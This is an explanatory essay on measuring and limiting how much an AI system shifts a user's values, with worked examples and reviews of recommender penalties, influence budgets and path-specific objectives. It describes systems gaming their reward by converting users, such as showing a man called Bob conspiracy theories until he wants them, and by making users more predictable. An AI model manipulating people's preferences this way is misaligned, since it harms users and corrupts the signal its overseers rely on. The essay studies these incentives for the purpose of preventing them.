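# Estimating how far an AI policy moves a person's values from the course they would otherwise have taken

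## What a value trajectory is and why its counterfactual is never observed

People's values change over a lifetime, and the AI systems they use can now contribute to that change. Recommender systems choose what people read and watch, and chatbots advise them, console them and argue with them, often daily and for months. Researchers usually define a system's influence on a person as the difference between the values the person comes to hold while using it and the values the same person would have held if the system had behaved differently, or if they had never used it. The idea comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, and researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, have since expressed it mathematically. The definition is hard to apply because no one can observe the values the person would otherwise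 have held.

### The terms

Suppose a woman named Ruth talks to an AI assistant every day about her work, her family and what to do with her evenings. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) includes a month-long study, run with OpenAI, of how daily AI conversations like hers change people's preferences.

Ruth's value state is what she cares about at one moment. Modellers represent it in various ways and mostly call it her "preferences". Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use a list of numbers, one for each dimension along which pieces of content differ, to calculate how much a user values any item. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use a reward function, a rule that scores whatever the AI might do and can depend on anything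 that affects the person's judgement, including moods and beliefs. For Ruth we can use a single number, the weight she gives to getting ahead at work, from 0 (none) to 1 (nothing else counts). Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that preferences come in layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and commitments of identity to abstract values, and that the layers can conflict. One number is too crude to show that, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

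The sequence of her value states, month after month, is her value trajectory.

A policy is the rule by which the assistant chooses what to show, say or do, given what has happened so far. Statisticians who study treatments given over time use the word in the same sense. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025), a thesis on that subject, describes a policy as a map from a person's history to the next treatment. The thesis then focuses on treatment plans fixed in advance, but an assistant responds to what Ruth writes, which depends partly on what it told her last week. Two policies that open with the same greeting can therefore lead to very different conversations. Swapping another assistant's replies into the log of her chats wouldn't show how they would have gone with that assistant, because she would have typed other things.

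The baseline policy is whatever policy the comparison uses as its reference, possibly "do nothing", and the trajectory Ruth would have followed under it is her counterfactual trajectory. (Which baseline to pick is a dispute of its own.) Divergence measures the gap between the two trajectories. Write vₜ(p) for her value state at time t under the actual policy p, vₜ(b) for her value state at the same time under the baseline b, and d for some measure of distance between value states. Then

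D(p, b) = Σₜ d( vₜ(p), vₜ(b) )

where the sum runs over every time step in the period of interest. If values are single numbers, d can simply be the absolute difference. If they are vectors, Kanwal and Tran suggest ordinary geometric distance, and if they are probability distributions over choices or rankings, one of the standard measures of how far two distributions lie apart.

Kanwal and Tran define almost exactly this sum, but they average over all the ways a policy might play out before they measure the distance. Suppose the assistant would leave Ruth at either 0.36 or 0.76 with equal chance, depending on how the early conversations went, and that she would be at 0.56 without it. The average under the assistant is also 0.56, so their divergence is zero, even though the assistant moves her by 0.20 in either case. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing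 the whole distribution of trajectories. Under their definition, a policy influences a person if that distribution differs in any way from the one under an inaction policy. However, their test shows only whether a policy influences a person, not by how much.

### Three months, with and without

Ruth starts at 0.50. Without the system's influence, she would drift towards work by 0.02 a month. This kind of change is called natural change, and people undergo a lot of it. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements* that over months of real use, a person's goals shift with age, personality and circumstances, whatever the chatbot does.

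The assistant also pulls her towards 0.9, moving her a tenth of the remaining distance each month. In the first month the distance is 0.40, so the pull is 0.04, which together with the drift brings her to 0.56. The pull shrinks as she gets closer to 0.9, to 0.034 in the second month and about 0.029 in the third.

| Month | With the assistant | Without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
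| 1 | 0.560 | 0.520 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.614 | 0.540 | 0.074 |
| 3 | 0.663 | 0.560 | 0.103 |

A researcher who surveyed Ruth at the beginning and at the end would record a rise of 0.163. Of that rise, 0.060 would have happened without the assistant, so the divergence at month three is 0.103. The formula sums the divergence over the three months, which gives 0.217. This sum also reflects how long Ruth's values stay away from the course they would otherwise have taken, so it includes a large shift even if the shift later wears off.

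The before-and-after figure is too high in this example, but it can just as easily be too low. Suppose Ruth's natural change is instead a fall of 0.04 a month, perhaps because she has a new baby. The assistant's first pull of 0.04 cancels the fall, so she stays at 0.50, and the same happens in the next two months. Both surveys read 0.50, so the assistant looks harmless. Without it she would have been at 0.38, a divergence of 0.12, which is larger than in the original case.

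### Only one history happens

The column headed "Without it" exists only because the example stipulates it. For a real Ruth, nobody has those numbers.

Statisticians describe this situation with two potential outcomes for each person, the value that would be measured if the person received the treatment and the value that would be measured if they received the alternative, called the control. The effect of the treatment on that person is the first minus the second. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, stresses that an effect is always relative to some other cause, which is why a divergence is meaningless without a baseline. He also requires that the person could have received either the treatment or the control. Ruth could have used a different assistant or none, so it makes sense to ask about her counterfactual trajectory. But she cannot live the same three months twice,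 so we can never observe both of her outcomes, or the effect, which is the difference between them. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

Not observing the counterfactual sometimes causes little difficulty. In Holland's example of a light switch, anyone who wants to know what flicking it does can check the light before and after. He contrasts this with a child in fourth grade who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. Nobody will ever see how that child would have scored after spending that year on the standard one.

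Two assumptions, which Holland calls temporal stability and causal transience, hold for the switch but not for the child. Temporal stability means that the response to a condition does not depend on when someone applies it. Causal transience means that neither the first condition nor the measurement of its result changes the response to the next condition. If both assumptions held for Ruth, she could spend three months without the assistant and three months with it, and the difference between the two results would be the assistant's effect.

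Temporal stability fails as soon as Ruth's values change naturally between July and October. The experimental evidence on transience is mixed. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a conversation of at most ten minutes with an AI thinking partner moved participants' reported value priorities towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points, compared with a non-interactive AI control, and the shift had receded by the next task. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that people judged moral vignettes more strictly or more leniently after short discussions with a chatbot, and that the effect grew over at least two weeks. These results need not contradict each other, because the studies measured different things and the thinking partner did not argue for any particular view. But a single lasting effect is enough to undermine the design.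 A researcher who switched Ruth's assistant off and waited for her values to return to normal would have to know in advance that they do return, which is part of what the study was meant to find out.

Measurement makes the problem worse, because a monthly survey of Ruth's values may itself nudge them. Kanwal and Tran review decades of work on how people assemble preferences when asked for them, and how their answers shift with framing, question order and whether the task is to choose, rate or price.

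Another approach is to find a second person so similar to Ruth that their trajectory can stand in for the one we cannot observe. Laboratory scientists do this with carefully prepared samples, but as Holland notes, even they can only make the similarity plausible, not prove it. Such similarity is much less plausible between two people.

### Three questions

"How much does the assistant change people?" can mean at least three things, and an answer to one is often a poor answer to the others.

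The question may be how Ruth will change if a new policy starts now. Carroll and colleagues (2022) call this future preference estimation. They train a model on records of what past users saw and chose, give it one user's history so far, and simulate that user's future under a recommender that nobody has deployed yet. A company needs this kind of forecast when deciding whether to release an update. If it releases the update, it can check at least the behaviour the forecast predicted.

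It may refer to how Ruth would have changed if another policy had run from the start. The same paper treats this as a separate, harder problem called counterfactual preference estimation. The modeller has to infer Ruth's initial preferences from her recorded behaviour, then predict how they would have changed under the other policy, and no later observation can confirm the result.

The forecast and the backward-looking estimate differ widely in the worked example. Suppose that at month three someone considers switching the assistant off. Ruth would reach about 0.78 by month six if it stayed on and about 0.72 if it were switched off, so the forecast effect is roughly 0.06. Had she never used the assistant, she would have been at 0.62, so the backward-looking estimate of its effect by month six is 0.16. The forecast leaves out everything the assistant did in the first three months because it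 starts from Ruth's values at month three. Carroll and colleagues give this as their reason for wanting the backward-looking estimate, since earlier recommenders may already have pushed users to extremes, and a forecast that starts there would leave out that change.

The question may instead be how the average person in a population differs between two policies. Holland's "statistical solution" to the Fundamental Problem applies here. Researchers assign people to the policies at random, and the difference between the group averages estimates the average effect, even though each person's outcome under the other policy remains unobserved. The month-long study in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* used this design, randomly assigning people to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Mitchell and colleagues note that such trials typically last weeks, that participants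 drop out, and that people may chat differently when they know someone is logging their chats. Records of ordinary use avoid these problems but cannot by themselves establish cause. We also can't infer much about Ruth in particular from an average, since an average shift of 0.103 could mean that everybody moved by that much or that half the group moved by twice as much and the rest didn't move.

Divergence, as defined above for a single person, belongs to the question about Ruth's past. The evidence is best on the question about averages.

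### Why the gap matters

Training can favor systems that move a person's values away from the course they would otherwise have taken. A system rewarded for satisfying people can increase its reward by giving them what they want, or by changing what they want to something easier to supply. Some tastes are easier to serve because there is more content for them, or because the people who hold them engage more. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, add that a recommender can do well by making its users more predictable.

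A 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues gives a simple example in which a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or leave him alone. Bob initially does not want to see them, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who does. The system is scored at each step by the values Bob holds at that step. The first exposure scores minus 100 and each later one plus 100, so over three or more steps the best policy is to convert him and keep showing him the theories. By the end Bob is truly satisfied, so a satisfaction score would not detect the problem. Detecting it requires comparing him with the Bob who would have existed if the system had left him alone.

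It is less clear whether commercial systems find such strategies in practice. In simulations by Carroll and colleagues (2022), a recommender trained for long-run engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point, but the researchers had designed the simulated users to create an incentive for this. It is clearer that ordinary training does little to prevent such strategies. According to Mitchell and colleagues, current reinforcement learning for language models considers only people's immediate preferences and does not penalise changes in those preferences over time.

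A large divergence is not always bad. Good teachers and good therapists produce one. Researchers disagree about what a designer should do, and their proposals fall into three groups. The first is to estimate the path a person's values would have taken naturally and penalise the system for moving them off it. The second is to train the system so that it gains nothing from effects that pass through what Farquhar and colleagues call "delicate" state, meaning parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, that are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. This removes the system's incentive to change values but does not limit the size of the divergence. The third is to judge a change by how it came about rather than by its size. This view builds on *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), which distinguishes between preference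 change as such, permissible change and outright manipulation.

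## The case for penalising departure from natural change

Designers who want to stop a system from changing people for the worse have no agreed list of good changes to work from. People disagree about whether becoming more ambitious, more devout or less interested in politics is an improvement, and the same person may answer differently before and after the change. The idea of penalising departures from natural change, which goes back to a 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues, requires only that we can name a few kinds of change we trust. Even if that list is incomplete, we can flag whatever departs a long way from it. As long as a system stays close to the trusted changes, they write, "things shouldn't go too bad".

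Much of the case for this modest aim is that the usual alternative is worse. A recommender trained for engagement would score just as well if it overwrote what its users cared about, as long as they stayed engaged. Leaving preference change out of the objective therefore sets the penalty for every change, however drastic, at zero, which is not a neutral choice. Carroll and colleagues don't claim to know the right penalty, but they think zero is wrong, and they describe their penalty as a way of hedging their bets.

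The two mistakes also differ in how easy they are to notice. A person may still want a change that the penalty has blocked, and she can complain, whereas someone the system has converted, like Bob, has no complaint. That is a reason to accept more mistakes of the first kind. It helps that the proposal treats a large departure as grounds for investigation, not proof of wrongdoing. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), which Carroll co-wrote, warns that equating manipulation with any significant change in preference has serious drawbacks.

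An example from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues shows why a designer might need such a cautious default. An AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman, Diana, or leave her alone. While she is tired she would rather be left alone, but nudging makes her energetic, and then she wants the nudges. Bob's case has the same mathematical structure. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, yet an objective based only on that structure must treat them alike. A designer who can't specify the difference has to choose which mistake to risk, and penalising departure means risking the one that leaves people closer to where they would have been anyway.

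### Two kinds of trusted change

Carroll and colleagues call the trusted changes "safe shifts" and propose two baselines for them. The cruder baseline is the person's initial preferences, and using it means trusting no change.

A system that holds people to their initial preferences is not neutral either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models an assistant that stores a picture of its user's values, built from past interactions, and pulls the user back towards it. Suppose Ruth's assistant has her stored at 0.50 and each month pulls her a tenth of the way back, while she drifts towards work by 0.02 a month as before. After a year she would be at about 0.64, compared with 0.74 without the assistant. This gap of 0.10 is about as large as the one the career-minded assistant opened in three months, even though this assistant aims only to serve the values Ruth started with.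 The effect is also hard to notice, because a person kept close to her old values will probably go on endorsing them.

Some people want their preferences to change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) gives the example of one of its authors, who dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that held him to his initial preferences would prevent a change he wants.

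The second baseline allows for change. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would define natural change as how a user would change if they could see and process all the available content and decide for themselves how to develop. No such user exists, so they substitute a recommender that picks content at random and call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". A random feed at least removes the recommender's agency, but whether it is a fair baseline is debatable.

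They use both baselines because each partly offsets a fault in the other. They say they don't want a system that actively tries to keep people as they are, but blindly minimising departure from initial preferences would produce one.

### What the formula compares

In their model, a user's preferences and a piece of content are both lists of numbers, and the value of the content to the user is the inner product of the two: multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the results. Let xₜ be the item the user picks at step t under the policy p, uₜ(p) the preferences they hold at that point, and uₜ(s) the preferences they would have held under the safe shift s. The penalty is then

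D(p, s) = Σₜ E[ xₜ · uₜ(p) − xₜ · uₜ(s) ]

where E stands for the average over chance. In words, take the content that the user actually picked, score it by the preferences they now have, score it again by the preferences they would have had, and subtract. A high D means that the content pleases the current user and would not have pleased the person they would otherwise have been.

The training objective is engagement minus a weighted penalty for each baseline. A little algebra shows what this asks of the system. Let C be the total score of the chosen content by current preferences, which is the ordinary measure of engagement. Let I be the score of the same content by initial preferences and N its score by natural preferences. The two penalties are C − I and C − N, so with weights ν₁ and ν₂ the objective becomes

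C − ν₁(C − I) − ν₂(C − N) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)C + ν₁I + ν₂N

The penalty becomes a weighted average of scores from three versions of the user: the current user, the user who first arrived, and the user who would have developed under a random feed. In the experiments, the three scores have equal weight, which corresponds to ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3.

### The simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because nobody can directly observe a real person's preferences to check the result. Each user's preference and each piece of content is a direction on a circle. The value of content to a user ranges from 1 when it points the same way as their preference to −1 when it points the opposite way. Users start at around 130 degrees. At each step, they tend to adopt preferences that they expect the next feed to satisfy, and they expect that feed to resemble the most common content in the last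 one. A recommender can therefore shift users' preferences through what it shows them. Moving them towards 80 or 270 degrees can increase engagement, because users choose less randomly there, especially near 270, and less random users engage more.

On a random feed, most users drift towards 80 degrees. A recommender trained for long-run engagement drives them to 270.

In the first test, the researchers used the true rules by which users change for both training and scoring, so that errors in estimating preferences from clicks could not distort the result. They compared long-horizon recommenders, which maximise reward over many steps, with short-sighted ones, which maximise only the current step's reward. The first three columns below give the scores they report, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories, and the last two are differences between those scores.

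| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences | D from initial | D from natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 2.59 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | −0.93 | 0.71 |

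Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender has the highest engagement of the four, 7.49, so anyone who looked only at engagement would deploy it. But it scores worst on both other measures. Its content scores about zero by the preferences users arrived with, and below zero by the preferences they would naturally have developed. The second score is lower because the recommender drives people in a direction 140 degrees from where they started and 170 degrees from where most of them would have drifted.

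The penalty changes the outcome a great deal. The long-horizon recommender trained with it scores 6.21 by users' initial preferences and 4.57 by their natural ones, and their preferences stay visibly closer to both baselines. Engagement falls by about 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this slightly lower, but a company that depends on engagement would not consider the drop slight. But part of the 7.49 comes from users whom the recommender trained without the penalty had made easier to please, so the users lose less than the drop suggests.

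They also add up the three scores and treat the sum as a better stand-in for true value than any single score. On that measure, the long-horizon recommender improves from 6.33 to 16.05. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second recommender was trained to maximise that sum. The more informative result is that there is a policy that all three versions of the user rate fairly highly. The short-sighted recommender trained with the penalty didn't find it, and they describe its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary.

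D is not a true distance, because it can be negative. In the table, the long-horizon recommender with the penalty has a D of −0.93 from initial preferences. This means that the content it showed suited users' initial preferences better than their preferences at the time they saw it.

For example, suppose a user's preferences began at 0 degrees and are now at 90. If the system shows content at 90 degrees, the current user values it at 1 and the initial user at 0, so D is 1. If it shows content at 45 degrees, both value it at about 0.71, so D is 0. If it shows content at 0 degrees, D is −1. The user's preferences have moved 90 degrees in all three cases, but D can be positive, zero or negative depending on the content the system shows.

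A low D does not show that a person's values have stayed close to the baseline, because D can miss a large change in values that the content doesn't bear on, and a positive term in one week can cancel a negative one in another. D is also not a divergence in the sense defined earlier. Because the objective subtracts D, a negative value raises the system's score, which rewards it for serving people's former tastes at the expense of their present ones.

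D can be defended as a guide to what a system should show. It tests whether the person who would otherwise have existed would have been content with the feed, and a recommender that passes has less to gain from changing anyone's values. Carroll and colleagues also say that other measures could easily replace it. But an auditor who wants to know how far people's values have moved needs a different measure.

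### Influence as any difference at all

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues compares the histories of the values themselves, not the scores of the content. The baseline is the distribution of a person's value trajectories when the system does nothing, which they call the "natural reward evolution", and any departure from it counts as influence:

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction)

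where θₜ is the state that determines how the person would judge things at time t. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person in this sense.

Carroll and colleagues deliberately define an incentive for influence broadly. An objective that rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible has nothing to do with anyone's values, but under their definition it creates an incentive for influence if random behaviour happens to shift what people want. Narrower definitions would count that shift as an accidental side effect. Carroll and colleagues include side effects because these are not reliably harmless.

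This definition has none of D's faults. Opposite shifts can't cancel out, and a change counts even if the feed doesn't cover its subject. Its weakness is that it doesn't measure how large a change is.

The same paper examines two objectives that use the natural reward evolution as their baseline. The "natural-shifts reward" scores each thing the system does by the values the person would probably have held at that moment under inaction:

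Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

R_θ is the reward function of a person in state θ. It scores an action aₜ together with the situation before it, sₜ, and the situation after it, sₜ₊₁. This is close to keeping only the natural-preference score from the 2022 objective. It should remove the incentive to convert people, because a converted person's opinion no longer counts. In Bob's case it works, and the system leaves him alone.

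An objective that judges outcomes by the values a person would have had without the AI can still push them off their natural course. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he would keep wanting to be a poet and do nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it and rate his life at −10 per step. Under this objective the assistant would still push him into it, because the Derek who was left alone would rate a poet's life highly.

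A second example, closer to ordinary life, has the same flaw. Clickbait gives readers a quick reward but leaves them disillusioned with the feed, so they get less out of the feed afterwards. Readers who had never seen clickbait would still enjoy it. If the objective uses those readers' scores, the best policy is to serve clickbait every time, even to real readers who stopped enjoying it long ago. In both examples the objective specifies whose judgement counts but doesn't limit what happens to the actual person.

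The other objective, "constrained real-time reward", sets that limit. The system may satisfy people according to the values they hold at each moment, but only with policies that leave the distribution of their value trajectories exactly as it would have been under inaction. By definition, such policies do not influence people's values.

The price is that very little remains for the system to do. Carroll and colleagues work out the optimal policies for five toy cases, including Bob, Diana, Derek and the clickbait feed. In all five, the policy they list for this objective is the default action, which for the feed means serving ordinary news and for the others means doing nothing. A tutor under the same constraint could not leave a pupil fonder of algebra than he would otherwise have been. They note that both objectives give up on an AI system helping someone to improve on their natural course,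 although in education and therapy such help may be the main reason to build the system. (Their own alternative, which allows influence only if every version of the person prefers the outcome to inaction, is often just as restrictive.)

How bad this is depends on the case. Carroll and colleagues mark leaving Diana alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess. A rule that errs towards leaving people's values alone may be tolerable for an entertainment feed. It is much harder to accept for an assistant that people consult every day about work and family, since almost any useful answer will change what they care about at least a little.

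### A budget for influence

The obvious repair is to allow some influence and limit the amount. Kanwal and Tran propose this under the name "bounded influence". They compare a candidate policy p with a baseline policy b and measure, at each time step, the distance between the person's expected preference states under the two:

Δₜ = d( E[θₜ | p], E[θₜ | b] )

where θₜ is now the person's preference state. A policy is admissible only if the sum of these distances over the whole period is no more than a budget B and no single Δₜ exceeds a limit δ. Within those bounds, the system may pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being.

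Under the 2022 penalty, a system will still shift a person's values if the engagement it gains outweighs the penalty. A budget caps the shift, however much engagement a larger one would bring. Unlike constrained real-time reward, a budget allows a small or temporary shift.

Ruth's three monthly gaps totalled 0.217, so they would fit a quarterly budget of 0.25 but exceed one of 0.20. Kanwal and Tran intend the limit on single steps to restrain the speed of change, but Δₜ is the whole gap at time t, including everything that opened up earlier. With δ at 0.05, Ruth's assistant breaks the limit in the second month, when the gap reaches 0.074, even though it never widened the gap by more than 0.040 in one month. Another assistant could open a gap of 0.05 on the first day and hold it there indefinitely without breaking the limit. To restrain speed, the limit would have to apply to how much the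 gap grows from one step to the next.

The cumulative budget counts a shift again in every period it persists, so any lasting change, however small, eventually uses up a fixed budget. Suppose Ruth's assistant has used 0.217 of a budget of 0.25 after three months and then tries to have no further effect on her. If the gap stays at 0.103, the fourth month brings the total to 0.320, which exceeds the budget. To stay within it, the assistant would have to push her most of the way back towards her baseline, which would be a new intervention in her values, and perhaps one she would resent. A designer who wants to permit lasting changes has to let the budget grow with the total length of time, or limit the size of the gap instead of its running total.

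The rule also misses the case described earlier, in which an assistant might push Ruth either way by the same amount, because it averages preference states before measuring the distance. A designer could fix this by applying the budget to the distance between whole distributions of trajectories.

Even with these repairs, a budget only partly answers the charge of excessive caution. It lets a system act, which the strict constraint in the toy cases does not, but it measures only how far a person moves, not in which direction. If a good tutor and a skilled propagandist would each move someone by 0.10, any budget that allows the tutor also allows the propagandist. A system that maximises its estimate of a person's well-being will also tend to use its budget wherever that raises the estimate most, and if the estimate is wrong, that could be on exactly the influence the budget was meant to prevent.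 This may be why bounded influence is only one of five conditions in Kanwal and Tran's framework, another being that the person, looking back, should endorse what happened. Ashton and Franklin found the reasoning behind the 2022 penalty promising, but because the penalty too treats welcome and unwelcome shifts alike, they concluded that causal analysis alone was not enough.

Kanwal and Tran have a better answer to the charge of caution, which is that the baseline can include some intervention. For an educational system, they suggest, the right comparison may be a human tutor. The ordinary effects of good teaching then use up none of the budget, because a tutor would have them too, and only the system's further effects count. This makes room for useful influence without a looser limit, though it moves much of the moral judgement into the choice of baseline. Kanwal and Tran leave that choice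 open, along with the distance measure and the values of B and δ. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention fails when a person's existing course is itself harmful. For someone whose addiction is getting worse, a tight budget measured from that course would limit how far the system could help them recover.

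## The case for removing the incentive to change values

A penalty and a budget both require the designer to decide how much influence is too much. Farquhar and colleagues avoid that decision. If a system gets no reward by changing a person's values, training gives it no reason to try. Its designers only have to specify which parts of the world the system may not use as a means to its ends, without listing good values or setting a limit on change.

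The best argument for removing the incentive is that training then no longer favours any way of shifting people's values, including ways that no designer has thought of and no monitor would recognise. Training tries out an enormous number of behaviours and keeps those that score well, so if shifting values raises the score, it will tend to find effective ways of doing so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) notes that a designer who manages incentives can discourage a whole class of strategies without knowing what each one looks like. A penalty, by contrast, catches only the changes its measure detects, and D misses quite a few.

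The approach also leaves people free to change. Krueger and colleagues often prefer an AI with no incentive to alter someone's preferences over one with an incentive to preserve them, because they don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. An assistant on a fixed budget might have to push Ruth back towards her baseline, but one that gains nothing from her values either way has no such reason to interfere. If a friend talks her into leaving her job, this assistant starts helping her with whatever comes next.

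Removing the incentive still requires an estimate of how Ruth's values would otherwise have developed, but only in training, where it supplies the values used to score the system's actions. A penalty compares that estimate with what actually happened to her, so an error in the estimate becomes an error in judging how far the system moved her values. With the incentive removed, a bad estimate means the system serves her less well, but it has no incentive to change her values as long as its actions cannot affect the estimate.

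### Why leaving values out of the reward is not enough

Farquhar and colleagues give several reasons it may be hard to write a reward for a delicate state such as Ruth's values. Designers may have no defensible ranking of the alternatives, as with political views, or may not trust themselves to describe the ranking they have. The law may forbid the reward, as it might forbid rewarding a trading system for moving a market price. People may also have deliberately divided responsibilities, as when judges apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

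A policy can have an incentive to change the delicate state even when the designer leaves that state out of the reward. For example, a reward for clicks doesn't mention anyone's values, but people's values affect what they click on.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which are drawings of decision problems, to spot this kind of indirect gain. One node stands for the system's decision, others for what its designers train it to increase, and the rest for features of the world. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. In the paper's example, a recommender's choice of posts affects the user's opinions, and posts and opinions both affect clicks.

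The system has an "instrumental control incentive" over the user's opinions if choosing how to influence them, separately from everything else its posts do, would change the expected clicks. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the feature in question, to the reward. The recommender's diagram has such a path. For instance, it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on, so posts that stir up strong emotions can lead to more clicks. The test needs only the shape of the diagram, so it is easy to apply early in a design, but it doesn't measure how strong an incentive is.

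They propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences. The recommender's posts can't change that model, so changing the user's opinions can't increase the reward. However, the model must predict what the user would click on with their original preferences, and ordinary click records already contain the effects of earlier posts. They suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if a user saw it alone.

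### The path-specific objective

Farquhar and colleagues extend this idea to systems that act over many steps. They divide the state of the world into a delicate part z, such as Ruth's values, and a "robust" part s, which is everything else that matters. To score a possible action a, the designer first picks a default action ā and a policy for the steps that follow. The designer then estimates how the delicate state would evolve after ā. Finally, training works out the reward for a as if the delicate state had evolved in that way, while letting a have its usual effects on the rest of the world. Ordinary training maximises

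E[ Σₖ R( sₖ(a), zₖ(a) ) ]

and the path-specific objective replaces this with

E[ Σₖ R( sₖ(a), zₖ(ā) ) ]

where R is the reward at step k. In the diagram, the change removes the arrows into the delicate state both from the system's actions and from the robust state. If only the arrows from actions went, the assistant could still gain by steering Ruth into a job that would change what she cares about.

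Suppose Ruth's assistant can open this month's conversations by playing up her ambitions or by sticking to the matter at hand. The weight she gives to work is now 0.50. By next month it would rise to 0.56 if the assistant played up her ambitions, and drift to 0.52 under the plain approach. She slightly prefers the plain approach this month, rating it 0.31 against 0.30. Next month's advice will be about work, and her rating of it will equal the weight she gives to work by then. Ordinary training adds the two months' ratings, so it favours playing up her ambitions (0.30 + 0.56 = 0.86) over the plain approach (0.31 + 0.52 = 0.83). The path-specific objective, with the plain approach as the default, uses 0.52 in both sums. The totals become 0.82 and 0.83, so it favours the plain approach.

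Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate how the delicate state evolves. The last column of the table below shows each method applied to Ruth at month three, using the figures from the original example and assuming that the designer knows her natural drift.

| Estimate | What it assumes about the delicate state | What the designer needs | Ruth at month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | It evolves as it would under a policy the designer trusts | A simulation of the whole system, including the person | 0.560 |
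| State baseline | It follows a set rule, such as a steady drift | Knowledge of how it tends to change | 0.560 |
| Fixed state | It stays where it is | A record of its present value | 0.500 |
| Ordinary training | It evolves as it does under the system's own policy | Nothing further | 0.663 |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled of the three, and the other two rougher substitutes for when a full simulation isn't feasible. All three remove the incentive as long as the estimate does not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated.

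### An ice cream and a river

A toy example shows how the fixed state works. An agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. If it takes the long path, it arrives too late and earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, blocking the way. The agent can also push the person into the river, which earns no reward itself but clears the path.

Under ordinary training, barging earns 0 but opens the way to a reward of 10, while the long path earns 1, so the agent barges. The path-specific objective calculates rewards as if the person stayed on the path. Barging then earns 0 and no longer leads to the 10, so the best reward is the 1 from the long path.

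To check the results, Farquhar and colleagues also scored each agent with a penalty of 11 for barging. A designer could easily write such a penalty for this example but not for somebody's political beliefs.

| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | With the penalty for barging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
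| Path-specific, with a 10 per cent chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long path, but takes the short one after an accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The agent in the last row sometimes knocks the person into the river by mistake. At its next decision the person is already in the water, so the objective holds that position fixed instead, and the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as a strength because the agent responds to changes in its surroundings without causing them for its own benefit.

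An assistant trained in this way would likewise serve whatever values Ruth now has, regardless of how she came to have them. She would probably want that if a friend's advice had changed them. It is less comfortable if the assistant changed them by accident, because the assistant would then benefit from the change.

### Drift without an incentive

Their second experiment uses a recommender simulation built by Krueger and colleagues, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Neural networks recommend articles and learn from the clicks. Users who get good recommendations become more active, and all users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Every ten steps, a procedure called population-based training replaces the worst-scoring networks with copies of the best. Krueger and colleagues had found in their own experiments that this selection made users' interests change faster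 and further. Because the selection is based on a longer period than a single recommendation, it can favour networks that have made their users easier to predict.

Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the service, reasoning that a recommender may fairly earn loyalty by being good. They changed only the score that decides which networks get copied, calculating it as if users' interests had followed one of the three estimates. The fixed state kept interests as they were at the start, the policy baseline simulated how they would change under random recommendations, and the state baseline slightly strengthened each user's preference for their favourite topic at every step.

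Over 100 random seeds, all three versions left users' interests closer to where they began than ordinary selection did, and the policy baseline did best by a small margin. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, the change in loyalty was about the same, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. These drawbacks are small compared with the engagement lost under the 2022 penalty, though that loss occurred in a different simulation.

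But interests still drifted, even under a completely random policy, because the simulated users come to like what they are shown. A good recommender increases the drift without any incentive to do so, since accurate recommendations tend to repeat the same topics.

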